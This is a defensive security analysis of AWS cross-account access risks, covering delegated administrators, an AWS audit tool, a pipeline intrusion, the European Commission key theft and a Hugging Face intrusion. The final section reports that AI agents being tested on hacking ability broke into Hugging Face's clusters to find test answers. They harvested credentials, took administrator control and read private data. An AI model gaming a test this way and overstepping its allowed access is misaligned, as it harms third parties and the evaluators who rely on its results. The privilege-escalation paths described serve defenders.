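On June 4, 2025, about a month before Cymulate published the study, AWS created a new policy, AmazonGuardDutyFullAccess_v2, instead of fixing the original. A condition in the new policy limits the delegation permissions to GuardDuty and its malware protection feature, so a holder can still register a delegated administrator for GuardDuty but not for Identity Center or StackSets.

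AWS left the original policy unchanged because its services do not remove permissions from managed policies. A customer's system might need the permission that was removed. This is a reasonable rule for avoiding outages, but it means that a security correction reaches only customers who detach the old policy from each user and role and attach the new one.

AWS told Cymulate that from August 26, 2025, customers would be unable to attach the old policy, but that identities which already had it would keep working. AWS's *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty* gives a later date, March 13, 2026, for the policy's deprecation. AWS edited the old policy as late as February 2026 but left the permission to register delegates unrestricted.

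The names can also mislead an auditor. Zamir calls the two policies version 1 and version 2, but in AWS they are separate policies, each with its own version history. The old one had reached its ninth version by February 2026. A search for its first version would find nothing, and an auditor who saw "version 9" might assume it was the newer policy.

Replacing the policy also does not remove the same permission from other policies. A company may have its own deployment policy, written years ago, that lets its holder register delegates for any service. Companies should check every identity in the management account for the permission and restrict it to a named service wherever someone needs it.

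Delegated administrators are registered rarely enough that a company can alert on every registration. Some services, including GuardDuty, have their own registration request as well as the general one, and Zamir recommends monitoring both. A company that removes a hostile delegate still has to clean up what the delegate created. The permissions and assignments that an Identity Center delegate made stay in place after deregistration, and a role that a StackSets delegate deployed can also remain.

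### The case for delegating anyway

The main alternative to delegation, running everything from the management account, is usually worse. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security benchmarks, recommends delegating both organization policies and the services that support delegation. Tenable's *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies* reproduces the reasoning for organization policies, which is that fewer people need access to the management account and the company can apply SCPs to the account that does the work instead. AWS gives much the same reasons.

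Registering a delegated administrator gives a second account part of the management account's power, while the management account keeps all of its own. The company then has two accounts to protect. The change is worthwhile if the company removes people and programs from the management account and guards the delegate well. If the old administrators stay in the management account, the delegate only adds another path for attackers.

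SCPs may not effectively limit an account that manages them, because it may be able to detach the ones that apply to itself. The delegation policy can prevent this by excluding the branch that contains the delegate, along with any other accounts whose protections the delegate should not change.

### Ranking accounts by delegated power

Companies often decide how strictly to protect an account based on what it contains. A delegate may contain little more than a few settings and an audit log and still control every production system. Zamir proposes ranking accounts by the power the company has delegated to them. He puts an Identity Center delegate in Tier 0, the tier for systems whose loss would put control of the rest of the organization at risk.

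Zamir assigns a tier only to Identity Center, but the same method works for other powers.

| Power delegated to the account | What an intruder there could do | Suitable tier |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Center | Enter any member account as an administrator, and possibly the management account | 0 |
| StackSets | Create an administrator role in any member account | 0 |
| Central root access | Remove a protective bucket policy or enable recovery of a root password | 0 |
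| SCPs for the whole organization | Lift the limits on other member accounts | 0 |
| SCPs for a test branch only | Lift the limits on test accounts | Same as the most sensitive account in the branch |
| Access Analyzer only | Read the organization's structure and find badly configured access | Below 0, but above an ordinary account |

An account with several delegated powers belongs in the tier of the strongest one. Companies tend to gather their security services in one account, which makes them easier for one team to run. AWS's *Security OU*, part of its reference design, makes a single Security Tooling account the delegate for 13 services, including Access Analyzer, GuardDuty and central root access, though it puts Identity Center in a different account. An analyst who needs only GuardDuty's reports then works in an account that can also open root sessions across the organization. The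 company has to use permissions inside that account to keep the analyst from opening those sessions, and one broad administrator role could undo that separation.

Securosis recommends dedicated accounts for delegated administration. This keeps ordinary applications, with their vulnerable software and frequent changes, away from the delegated powers. It also makes the ranking easier, because each account has only one purpose to assess. A small company may not have enough staff to run a separate account for each service, but it can at least keep the Tier 0 powers and the reporting tools in different accounts.

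The ranking also has to account for role chains. If a build pipeline can assume an administrator role in the StackSets delegate, whoever controls the pipeline can deploy to every member account. The pipeline's account therefore belongs in Tier 0 too, even if the company has delegated nothing to it. To keep the account out of Tier 0, the company has to remove the pipeline's access or limit it to a role that cannot use StackSets.

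## An AWS audit tool that let low-security accounts into sensitive ones

An account can also gain access across an organization without delegation, because many security and cost tools use ordinary roles to inspect other accounts. AWS publishes one such tool, Account Assessment for AWS Organizations. Token Security's *AWS Built a Security Tool. It Introduced a Security Risk* (2025) describes a customer that installed the central part of the tool in a development account, as AWS's instructions allowed. The development account could then assume roles in the production and management accounts.

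### How the tool works

AWS released the tool in November 2022 to help companies find out how their accounts depend on one another, for example before a merger. The chain of three roles is an example of why companies need such a tool.

The tool has a hub-and-spoke design. The company picks one account as the hub, which runs the scanning programs and hosts a web page where staff can read the results. In every account it wants to assess, the company installs a spoke role that trusts the hub. The scanning programs, up to 100 at a time, assume these roles and save their findings in the hub's database (AWS, 2024). The management account gets a separate role, which lets the hub read the organization's structure, policies and list of delegated administrators.

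The spoke roles trust only the hub account, so an intruder there can get into every assessed account, but taking over one assessed account gives no access to the others.

### The development account

In its 2024 guide, AWS told customers to install the hub in "any member account in your AWS Organization except the Organizations management account". The exception followed AWS's usual advice to keep workloads out of the management account. But "any member account" includes a sandbox where new employees try things out, and the instruction didn't include advice on which account to choose.

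Token Security was investigating a role it had found in both the production and management accounts of a customer. In each account, the role trusted two roles in the development account, which had weaker security. The roles' odd names led the researchers to AWS's tool. They first assumed the customer had made a mistake, then read the instructions and found that these allowed the use of a development account.

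As AWS recommends, the trust policies named specific roles, two in this case, rather than the whole development account. This didn't help much, because someone with administrator permissions in that account could change who may use the roles or the code that runs with them.

A well-guarded security account is also a member account, so Token Security goes too far in arguing that AWS's instruction forced customers to use a less secure account. AWS's guide described a spoke role for member accounts and a narrower role for the management account. Token Security found the broader permissions in both places, so the customer also seems to have installed more than AWS described.

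### What the spoke roles could read

The spoke roles gave the hub a detailed view of each account, but only of its settings.

| What the hub could read | What an intruder could learn | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of roles and policies | Which roles are powerful or badly configured | The power to change them |
| Names of stored secrets | Which systems have passwords or keys worth stealing | The secrets themselves |
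| Names of storage buckets | Where valuable files probably are | The files |
| Encryption keys and their policies | Who may use each key | The key material and the data it protects |

This is reconnaissance, information that helps someone plan an attack. The roles gave no administrator permissions and no access to stored data. An intruder in the development account would still have needed another weakness, such as a careless trust policy or a public bucket, to take over production. Token Security acknowledges this but also writes that the path would make it much easier to gain control of the whole organization.

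AWS's *ListRoles* reference page shows that the list of roles includes each role's trust policy as well as its name. An intruder who has this information from every account can work out many of the possible role chains and choose the one that leads to the model weights. Otherwise, the intruder has to guess, and failed guesses may show up in logs.

AWS's *Use the solution* explains that, since version 1.1.0, the tool has scanned the organization's policies every night and stored the text of each one in the hub's database. Staff can search these policies by principal, action or resource. An intruder with access to the database can read the policies there without assuming any spoke role, so the other accounts' logs would show only the usual nightly scan.

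People can also read the results through the web page, which has its own logins, separate from AWS users and roles. A review of who can see the map of the organization should include these users. In the 2024 version, the company could make multi-factor authentication optional for these logins. The map can also remain after the tool is uninstalled, because AWS's uninstall instructions list deleting the database tables as a separate task.

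### AWS's correction

Token Security noticed the instruction on December 11, 2024, and reported it to AWS the next day. AWS acknowledged the concern on January 2, 2025, and confirmed on January 7 that the guide needed to change. After a discussion of the wording from January 13 to 17, AWS published the new version on January 28, 48 days after the discovery. Token Security published its findings on April 28.

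AWS now tells customers to protect the hub account "as carefully as the most sensitive target account" they intend to scan, because the hub can read policies and resource names, including bucket and secret names, in every assessed account. AWS still advises against using the management account. A warning on the tool's *Security* page also directs customers to the advice on choosing accounts.

The new wording did not change hubs that customers had already installed. Token Security recommends that companies that installed the tool before January 28, 2025, remove it unless the hub is in a highly secure account. If they still need the tool, it recommends reinstalling it in such an account. A company that installed the tool later but did not follow the advice has the same problem, so defenders should check which account contains the hub, regardless of when it was installed.

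Token Security sells a related product too, but the old instruction appears in AWS's own guide, and AWS replaced it. Token Security described only one customer and reported no case of anyone exploiting the weakness. The number of other companies that put the hub in a weakly protected account is unknown.

### The rule for tooling accounts

In general, an account that can enter others needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive account it can enter. Suppose a company ranks its accounts by sensitivity from 1 (a sandbox) to 4 (the weight account). A hub that can enter accounts ranked 1, 2 and 3 needs level 3 protection. If someone then installs a spoke role in the weight account, the hub needs level 4 protection, even though nothing in the hub account has changed. Any account that can assume the hub's role also needs level 4 protection.

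This can happen without anyone making a decision about the weights. AWS suggests using StackSets to install the spoke role in many accounts. If deployment is automatic, a new account that holds weights could have the role on its first day.

The idea behind the rule is older than this case. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* calls it the clean source principle, which requires everything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2019 against managing a system from a less trusted device. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* adds that a jump box, an intermediate machine that administrators connect through, does not solve the problem, because an intruder on the weak device can take over the administrator's session. A tooling account that anyone in development can enter on the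 way to production has the same weakness.

SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) describes violations of the rule as constant in modern companies, though SpecterOps develops software for finding them. According to Microsoft, the violations occur because most companies grew over decades and accumulated thousands of control relationships, some of which loop back on themselves.

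Microsoft's principle applies to control, so it doesn't cover a spoke role that only reads settings. AWS is stricter about the audit tool and recommends full protection even when the hub can read only names and policies. For a company with valuable model weights, the stricter approach is probably worth it. AWS estimated in 2024 that running the tool for 100 accounts cost about $20 a month, so the main expense of moving the hub should be staff time.

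Finding a suitable account to move it to is harder. Token Security suggests a tightly controlled infrastructure account, but concedes that some companies have none. The Security Tooling account in AWS's reference design is another candidate, since it already runs delegated security services. For a different tool that has a hub, AWS's *Prerequisites* page recommends an account with no other workloads, which leaves an intruder fewer ways in.

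A company without a well-protected account could leave the spoke role out of its most sensitive accounts and review those by hand, but the tool would then skip the accounts that most need an audit. Deselecting an account in the scan settings is not enough, because the role stays in the account and still trusts the hub.

### Scanners, backups, logs and cost reports

Many other tools also work from a central account. For example, *Create a consolidated report of Prowler security findings from multiple AWS accounts* (Virgilio, Durga and Di Fabio) describes running Prowler, an open-source security scanner, from one account to assess a whole organization. How dangerous each tool is depends on what its roles can do in the accounts it enters, and AWS's ready-made policies for common jobs are a convenient scale for comparing those permissions.

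| AWS policy | What it allows | What an intruder could do in a weight account |
|---|---|---|
| ViewOnlyAccess | List resources and see basic details | Find out where the weights are |
| SecurityAudit | Read settings and logs | Also study how the account protects them |
| ReadOnlyAccess | Read settings and stored data | Copy the weights, unless another policy or an encryption key prevents it |
| AdministratorAccess | Do anything in the account | Copy or delete the weights, or give others access |

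The name ReadOnlyAccess can mislead a reviewer. A role that cannot change anything sounds safe, but a thief needs only to read the weights.

Scanners fall at several points on this scale. Mondoo lets customers choose between SecurityAudit, the default, and ReadOnlyAccess. It also has a setting, on by default, that scans servers through snapshots, which are copies of their disks. A reviewer who looked only at the policy's name would miss the snapshot setting, and the disk of a server that runs a model may contain the model's weights.

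Tools that search for sensitive data usually have to read it. Prisma Cloud's data scanner has ReadOnlyAccess in every account it monitors. Proofpoint's *AWS Permissions* lists the rights its scanner uses to restore databases from snapshots and decrypt them, so that it can examine temporary copies. A hub with rights like these over a weight account needs the same protection as that account.

The customer cannot always provide that protection, because the hub sometimes belongs to the supplier. Prisma Cloud, for example, assumes its role from its own account. The customer can still require an external ID, limit what the role may read, or keep the role out of the weight account. In 2024, Datadog found that 10% of third-party integrations had permissions that let the supplier read all the data in an account or take over the account.

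Backup tools must read whatever they copy, and the account that stores the backups has its own copy of the weights. That account needs the same protection as the original, even if it cannot access any other account. Permission to restore backups can also be dangerous if it lets an intruder replace good weights with altered ones.

Logging can avoid most of this risk if each account sends its logs to a central account, which then needs no role in the others. An intruder in the central account could read the logs and perhaps delete evidence, but could not use the logging system to enter the other accounts. A logging tool that fetches the logs itself needs roles in those accounts, so the company should treat it like a scanner.

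Cost tools generally need the least access. CoreStack's *Onboarding Permissions for AWS* has separate policies for different functions, including one for reading cost data. A company that grants only that policy can keep the tool in a less protected account. The company should reconsider that placement if someone later turns on functions that change resources.

Tools that manage permissions are at the other extreme. ConsoleMe, an open-source example, runs in a central account and lets users edit policies and create roles. Its *Spoke Accounts* page covers the permissions it needs in other accounts. Anyone who controls such a tool may be able to give themselves access to the weights, so if the tool can change permissions across the organization, its account belongs in Tier 0.

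Alerts for dangerous roles can miss tools that have substantial privileges but are not administrators. Datadog's *AWS IAM role can assume a role with administrative privileges cross-account* describes a rule that flags any role able to assume an administrator role in another of the organization's accounts. By that description, the rule would not have flagged the audit tool's hub, because its spoke roles were not administrators. It would also miss a scanner that can copy the weights with ReadOnlyAccess. For an account that holds the weights, defenders need to list every outside role that can read stored data, even if it can't change anything.

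## From a build pipeline to cloud administrator in 72 hours: the UNC6426 intrusion

A build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and deploys code, has to change the accounts it deploys to, while a scanner mostly reads them. In 2025 an intruder took over one company's pipeline and became an administrator of the company's AWS production environment less than 72 hours after malicious code first ran on a developer's computer. The pipeline's deployment role could create other roles and choose their permissions, which made it nearly as powerful as an administrator.

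### From GitHub to AWS

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* describes the intrusion, which Google's incident response business, Mandiant, investigated. Google calls the intruder UNC6426. The report doesn't name the victim, and it counts days from the initial compromise instead of giving dates.

In August 2025 an unknown group added credential-stealing code to nx, a popular package of software development tools. The code ran on a developer's computer at the victim company when an editor plugin updated itself, and it stole the developer's token for GitHub, a service that hosts code and runs build pipelines. UNC6426 later got into the company's GitHub environment and extracted the credentials of a service account there.

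The company's AWS environment trusted GitHub through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service accept identities verified by another. When a pipeline runs, GitHub can issue a signed token that describes the run. AWS checks the token against a role's trust policy and, if it matches, returns temporary credentials for that role. Three days after the initial compromise, UNC6426 used the service account to get credentials this way for a role named Github-Actions-CloudFormation.

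UNC6426 then used CloudFormation to deploy a stack, AWS's term for the resources created from one template. The stack's only purpose was to create a new role with the AdministratorAccess policy. The intruder used that role to copy files from storage buckets, decrypt application keys and destroy production servers and databases. UNC6426 also made the company's internal GitHub repositories public.

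The company detected the intrusion three days after the initial compromise and quickly removed the intruder's access, so the AWS part of the attack probably took a day or less. Google Cloud recommends an alert for any administrator role that a pipeline creates. This would have warned the company earlier, but it would still have had little time to respond before the damage was done.

Google sells a rival cloud, and outsiders can't check its account of the intrusion because the victim is anonymous. Wiz's summary gives the same sequence of events but adds no independent evidence. The decisive step is easier to verify because AWS warns about it in its documentation.

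### Why the role's permissions understated its power

AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* warns that a principal that can create a role and attach any policy to it can give itself more permissions. AWS checks whether the principal may create roles, but not whether it already has the permissions the new role will get. The principal also writes the role's trust policy, so it can let an identity it controls assume the role.

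Google Cloud calls the victim's deployment role overly permissive but doesn't list its permissions. The table uses a hypothetical deployment role that can update a web application, create roles and attach any policy to them, and compares it with an administrator role that it creates. The last column shows the new role if the company requires it to have a permissions boundary that limits it to working on the web application.

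| Action | Deployment role's listed permissions | New administrator role | New administrator role with the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the web application | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create roles and attach any policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read customer files | No | Yes | No |
| Delete production databases | No | Yes | No |

The deployment role can't read customer files in any single request, but someone who controls it is two requests away from reading them. A reviewer who reads only the role's permissions would miss this. A count of transitive reach should therefore treat permission to create roles and attach any policy as administrator access to the account. Permission to attach policies can be enough alone if the holder can attach one to a role it already uses.

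CloudFormation can make this power even harder to see. According to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*, CloudFormation normally works with the permissions of whoever submits the template. If a company attaches a service role to the stack, CloudFormation instead uses that role's permissions for every operation on the stack. Anyone who can update the stack can then use those permissions through CloudFormation. A deployment role that appears to have only CloudFormation permissions could create an administrator this way if the service role is powerful enough. Google Cloud doesn't say whether the victim used a service role, but its advice to remove permissions from the deployment role suggests that the deployment role itself had too many.

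CloudFormation asks the caller to acknowledge that a template may create users, roles or policies. AWS intends this to make people review the permissions first. The acknowledgement can prevent accidents, but an intruder can also give it, as UNC6426 did.

### How a permissions boundary breaks the step

A permissions boundary is a policy that sets the maximum permissions of one user or role. It grants no permissions itself, so the user or role can do only what both its ordinary policies and its boundary allow. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user called Shirley, whose boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual servers. Even if she is then given a policy for creating users, she can't create any, because her boundary doesn't include that permission.

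The company can let a pipeline's deployment role create a new role only if the new role has a specified permissions boundary. AWS would then have rejected a template like UNC6426's unless it included that boundary.

AWS's *Secure CDK deployments with IAM permission boundaries* demonstrates this with the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a toolkit for describing cloud resources in code. By default, CloudFormation has full administrator permissions when it deploys CDK projects. The demonstration added a boundary that blocks access to AWS Config, a service that records and checks resource settings. A stack then failed when it tried to create a role without the boundary. When the stack included the boundary, AWS created the role, but the role couldn't change AWS Config.

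An intruder could also include the required boundary, so the protection depends on what the boundary allows. The demonstration's boundary allows everything except AWS Config and attempts to escape the boundary. That is fine for a demonstration, but in the victim's account, an administrator role with this boundary could still have copied the files and destroyed the databases.

A second example, in AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary*, is stricter. It attaches AdministratorAccess to a deployment role, but the boundary limits the role to five services and to managing a defined set of roles. New roles must have the same boundary, so they couldn't delete the production servers or databases that UNC6426 destroyed. These roles could still copy the files, because the boundary allows every action on every storage bucket. AWS calls that access overly permissive, and a company using the example should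 narrow it first.

A boundary for an account with valuable files should also explicitly deny access to them. Leaving the permission out isn't always enough, because some resource policies in the same account can still grant access. In an example from AWS, a user named Nikhil has a boundary that denies access to a log bucket, so he can't use the bucket even if the bucket's policy allows it. His boundary doesn't mention stored secrets, so he can read a secret if its policy grants him access by name.

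The deployment role must also be unable to remove the boundary, edit it or replace it with a weaker one. The restriction has to cover existing roles as well as new ones, or an intruder could attach a powerful policy to an old role that has no boundary.

Even a well-protected boundary may allow more than the deployment role can do. In the same AWS guide, an administrator called María lets Zhang create users within a boundary. Zhang can't read certain storage, but he can create a user who can, so AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting him with that storage. Defenders should likewise treat everything the boundary allows as access the deployment role has.

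### Banning privileged roles

A company can also stop the pipeline from creating roles at all. Google Cloud recommends removing permanent permission to create roles or attach policies to them, and granting it only temporarily or after a second person approves. If the deployment role had lacked that permission, UNC6426 could still have damaged whatever the role managed, but couldn't have used it to create an administrator.

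In a member account, an SCP can enforce the ban by denying those actions to every principal except a separate, well-guarded process for managing roles. Blocking only the AdministratorAccess policy by name would not be enough, because a custom policy can grant the same permissions.

Google Cloud suggests that a pipeline that only updates existing infrastructure should have permission to update stacks but not create them. An update can also add a role, which is why AWS requires the same acknowledgement for updates as for new stacks. A company therefore also needs to follow Google Cloud's accompanying advice against letting deployment roles create identities.

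The main argument against a complete ban is that developers often need new roles, for example to let a server send its logs to another AWS service or a small program process files. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* says that before boundaries existed, central teams often created all such roles, which caused delays as companies grew. AWS therefore recommends boundaries for the roles that developers create, but prefers SCPs for limiting the developers themselves, since one SCP can cover every principal in an account.

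Boundaries probably suit busy application accounts better than a ban on creating roles. In an account that rarely needs a new role, a ban causes little disruption and has fewer details to get wrong.

### If other accounts had trusted the deployment role

Neither Google Cloud nor Wiz reports movement between AWS accounts. Google Cloud mentions only the victim's production environment and doesn't say how many accounts it contained. The intruder moved from GitHub to AWS and gained more permissions there. The incident is therefore good evidence of how dangerous a deployment role can be, but it isn't a known case of role chaining across accounts.

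We can only infer what would have happened if other accounts had trusted the same role, but AWS supports such arrangements. A company that prepares an account for CDK deployments can list other accounts that may deploy to it, for example so that a central pipeline can serve the whole organization. AWS's *cdk bootstrap* warns that each listed account effectively gets the permissions CloudFormation uses for deployments. By default, those permissions let the listed account read and change any resource in the prepared account.

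If 40 accounts had trusted the victim's deployment role and let it deploy with administrator permissions, UNC6426 could probably have used the credentials it already had to enter all 40 and create an administrator in each. If one of them had been a weight account, keeping it separate from production would have offered little protection.

As with the audit tool, trust policies that named only the deployment role would not have helped much, because UNC6426 controlled that role. As an administrator, it could have kept access to the role even after the company repaired the pipeline.

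A boundary in the production account would not have protected the other 40 either. AWS says companies must apply a CDK boundary separately in each environment they prepare, so each account that trusts a pipeline needs its own limit on what the pipeline can do. Some accounts may only need to let the pipeline look up values, and AWS has a separate trust setting that allows lookups but not deployments.

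The rule for tooling accounts also covers the pipeline, including the GitHub repositories and service accounts that control it, even though they are outside AWS and SCPs don't apply to them.

### What short-lived credentials changed

Without OIDC, a company would typically store a long-lived AWS key in GitHub for its pipeline to use. OIDC replaces that key with temporary credentials, so an intruder can't find the key in a settings page or an old file, and any credentials they steal soon stop working. Google Cloud calls the method secure in principle.

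UNC6426 didn't need a stored AWS key because it could get new credentials through the pipeline. OIDC had removed the key but not the access it gave, which was available to anyone who could make the pipeline request the role. The GitHub token that the intruder started with was still a stored secret, and Google Cloud recommends replacing such tokens with ones that expire quickly and work only for specific repositories. Pipeline secrets remain a target, as The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reported in November.

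A company can narrow this authority by limiting the AWS role's trust policy to a specific repository and branch. This works best if another person must approve changes to that branch, because otherwise an intruder with a developer's access may be able to change the code that runs there. Google Cloud doesn't say how narrow the victim's policy was.

The changes UNC6426 made also remained after the credentials expired. A role created during a one-hour session stays in the account after the session ends, so the company has to find and delete it.

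## Credentials with wide reach at the European Commission and Hugging Face

UNC6426 used a deployment role to take over one company's production environment. In 2026, intruders at the European Commission and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained credentials that gave access to several environments. At the Commission, investigators traced the theft to a single AWS account, although the stolen key also had rights over other accounts. At Hugging Face, the intruders used a shared credential to move from one group of servers to the next.

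A stolen credential's potential reach is its holder's transitive reach, which a defender can work out from permissions before any break-in. Its observed reach is what investigators can show the intruder accessed. Observed reach is only a minimum estimate of potential reach, because it depends on what the intruder wanted, how long the access lasted and which logs the victim kept.

### The Trivy compromise

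Trivy is an open-source tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities, often inside build pipelines. In March 2026, attackers distributed versions of Trivy that stole credentials. Aqua Security, which publishes Trivy, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the European Commission received a compromised version through its normal software updates, and an intruder obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys on March 19.

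CERT-EU has high confidence in this explanation, though its evidence is circumstantial. The dates match, the attackers were after AWS credentials, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time.

The key gave control over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission. CERT-EU doesn't explain where the Commission ran Trivy or how Trivy could access a key with such rights. A vulnerability scanner doesn't need rights over other accounts, but malicious code inside it can take any credential it can read on the same machine. A review of the permissions the Commission had given Trivy could therefore have missed this risk. Such a review has to cover every credential that a pipeline exposes to the tools it runs.

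CERT-EU advises companies to give those credentials only the permissions they need and to control which version of a tool their pipelines run. Pipelines on GitHub often refer to a tool by a tag, a label that the publisher can later move to different code. CERT-EU recommends using a full hash instead, which identifies one exact version. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can move a tag but can't make new code match an old hash. A hash doesn't protect against a chosen version that was already malicious.

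### What the intruder took from the Commission

On the day of the theft, the intruder ran a tool that searches for more secrets and checks whether AWS credentials work. The intruder also used the stolen key to create a new access key for an existing user, which CERT-EU describes as an attempt to avoid detection. Disabling only the stolen key would have left the new one working, so the Commission had to find both.

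The first alerts came on March 24, five days after the theft. They pointed to possible misuse of AWS, a possible account compromise and an unusual amount of network traffic. The next day, the Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. On March 28, the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data, about 91.7 GB compressed and 340 GB uncompressed.

The compromised account was part of the service that hosts the EU's public websites on europa.eu. The data relates to up to 71 of the service's clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It includes names, usernames, email addresses and at least 51,992 files from outgoing email. Most of these files are automated notifications, but some replies to incoming messages may contain what members of the public wrote. The intruder didn't alter any websites or take them offline.

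All of the stolen data came from one account. An account boundary does not separate clients whose data is in the same account, so the theft could affect dozens of organizations without the intruder entering another account. Similarly, if a company keeps the weights of all its models in one separate account, they are isolated from its other systems but not from each other.

### Why the Commission case doesn't settle whether the boundary held

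CERT-EU writes that the key's management rights could have let the intruder move to other accounts, but that "no indication of such movement has been uncovered so far." Several different sequences of events could be consistent with that statement.

| What the intruder may have done | What complete logs would show | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried to enter another account | No requests to other accounts | Nobody tested the boundary |
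| Tried, and AWS refused | Denied requests | The boundary held against those requests |
| Tried and got in | Successful requests from the stolen key or a later credential | The key's rights let the intruder through |

CERT-EU doesn't mention any requests to the other accounts, whether denied or successful. The intruder may never have tried to get in, or may have got in somewhere with poor logs. CERT-EU doesn't specify which logs investigators checked in those accounts, and investigators were still analyzing the stolen databases when it published.

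The intruder probably never tried. Five days was enough time to explore, and a group that wants data to publish may be satisfied with 340 GB. An intruder looking for something specific, such as a model's weights, would have had more reason to continue.

The Commission had given the key rights over the other accounts, so AWS would have treated requests within those rights as authorized, whoever held the key. Even a successful move into those accounts would therefore not have meant that AWS's separation of accounts had technically failed. The extent of the key's rights is uncertain, because "management rights" could mean full administrator access to every account or something much narrower.

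The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of account boundaries. It is better evidence that the key had too much access, more than any vulnerability scanner could need.

### The connector that Hugging Face's clusters shared

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had harvested cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own models, which had been looking for the answers to its test of their hacking ability.

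A cluster here is a group of servers that run programs under Kubernetes, a widely used management system. Each cluster has its own administrators, identities and stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on July 27, 2026, reconstructs the intrusion in detail, and several security companies have since analyzed it.

The agents started with control of one program in one cluster. They obtained the AWS role of the server that ran it, and the cluster accepted them as that server. They then requested tokens for a storage component, which had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. This gave them full control of a server and, soon afterwards, the cluster's stored secrets. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that, after the initial break-in, nearly every step used a credential the systems were built to accept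 or a permission someone had already granted. The pattern is the same as in role chaining, but some of the identities used were Kubernetes identities.

One of the stored secrets contained 136 keys. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) calls storing them together the real weakness, because permission to read that one secret gave the agents every key. Delinea sells credential-management products, but the timeline supports its point. The secret included the credential for an internal connector, a service that gave other systems access to Hugging Face's clusters.

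Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential for many clusters and placed it in a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The agents used that credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Delinea's account of the timeline, they reached most of the clusters that accepted the credential. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the connector's rights to a provisioning error.

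Other stolen credentials also gave access beyond the program where the agents started, but Hugging Face describes only the connector's credential as shared across clusters.

| Credential | What it could open | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector credential | Every cluster that accepted it, as administrator | Entered most of those clusters |
| Private network key | Internal networks used by build systems | Enrolled 181 devices |
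| Signing key | Services that trusted tokens signed with it | Read the agents' own private datasets |
| GitHub app token | A few internal code repositories, with permission to change them | Proposed a change, but none shipped |
| Database password | One internal database | Read it, with no sign of changes or bulk copying |

OpenAI's technical report gives a smaller figure for the clusters, describing administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged program in another. Both companies place the agents in at least two clusters, but they disagree about how much control the agents had and how far they went. Hugging Face's account is probably more reliable because it owns the clusters and their logs, although neither company is neutral.

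### Clusters are not accounts

Hugging Face names clusters, not AWS accounts, as the boundaries. A company can run several clusters in one account or give each cluster its own account, so it isn't known whether the intruder moved between accounts.

A connector like this one could still link accounts that a company meant to keep separate. Suppose each cluster had its own AWS account, and no role in any account trusted a role in another. Someone with the connector credential could log in to each cluster as its administrator without assuming an AWS role, so AWS would not check any trust policy. They could then take over programs in that cluster and use their AWS roles, including any that can read valuable files. A firewall could block the connection, but someone reviewing only the trust policies would not find this path.

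A count of transitive reach for a weight account therefore has to include the administrators of any cluster that runs there and every service that holds a credential for the cluster.

### Where the agents met a refusal

Unlike the Commission case, the Hugging Face case includes records of denied access. According to Delinea, the server's AWS role did not have permission to make any of the changes the agents attempted in the cloud. Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The agents could not reach the production database behind the main site because it accepted only private connections from approved addresses.

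*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face engineer Adrien Carreira as saying that every destructive cloud request the agents made was a dry run, in which AWS checks whether the caller has permission but doesn't carry out the action. The refusals are still good evidence that the caller lacked permission, because AWS checks the same permissions either way. But they apply only to the credentials the agents tried, and the same intrusion involved a connector credential with broader permissions than the server's narrow role.

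### What happened to the models and datasets

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also verified that its published software packages were clean. The customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking tests. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset service, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories.

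*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading these findings too broadly. The logs that investigators reviewed showed no bulk copying, but that doesn't prove that no data was taken. The absence of unauthorized software changes doesn't mean that the agents lacked permission to make them, since they had write access to some repositories.

The main danger for model weights is copying, which checks for tampering can't detect because it leaves the original file unchanged. The evidence that other customers' models weren't stolen is Hugging Face's separate finding about which content the agents accessed, which depends on the company's logs.

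The agents were looking for test answers, so they had little reason to collect models. Their choices are therefore very weak evidence of what a thief with the same administrator rights could have taken.

### Alerts and response times

At 10:10 UTC on Saturday, July 11, the agents read the identity token of the program they controlled. By 22:43 they were using the connector credential to enter other clusters. A security team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed the whole sequence.

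Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signals during the attack, but it failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, after the agents had spent about two and a half days in its systems. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

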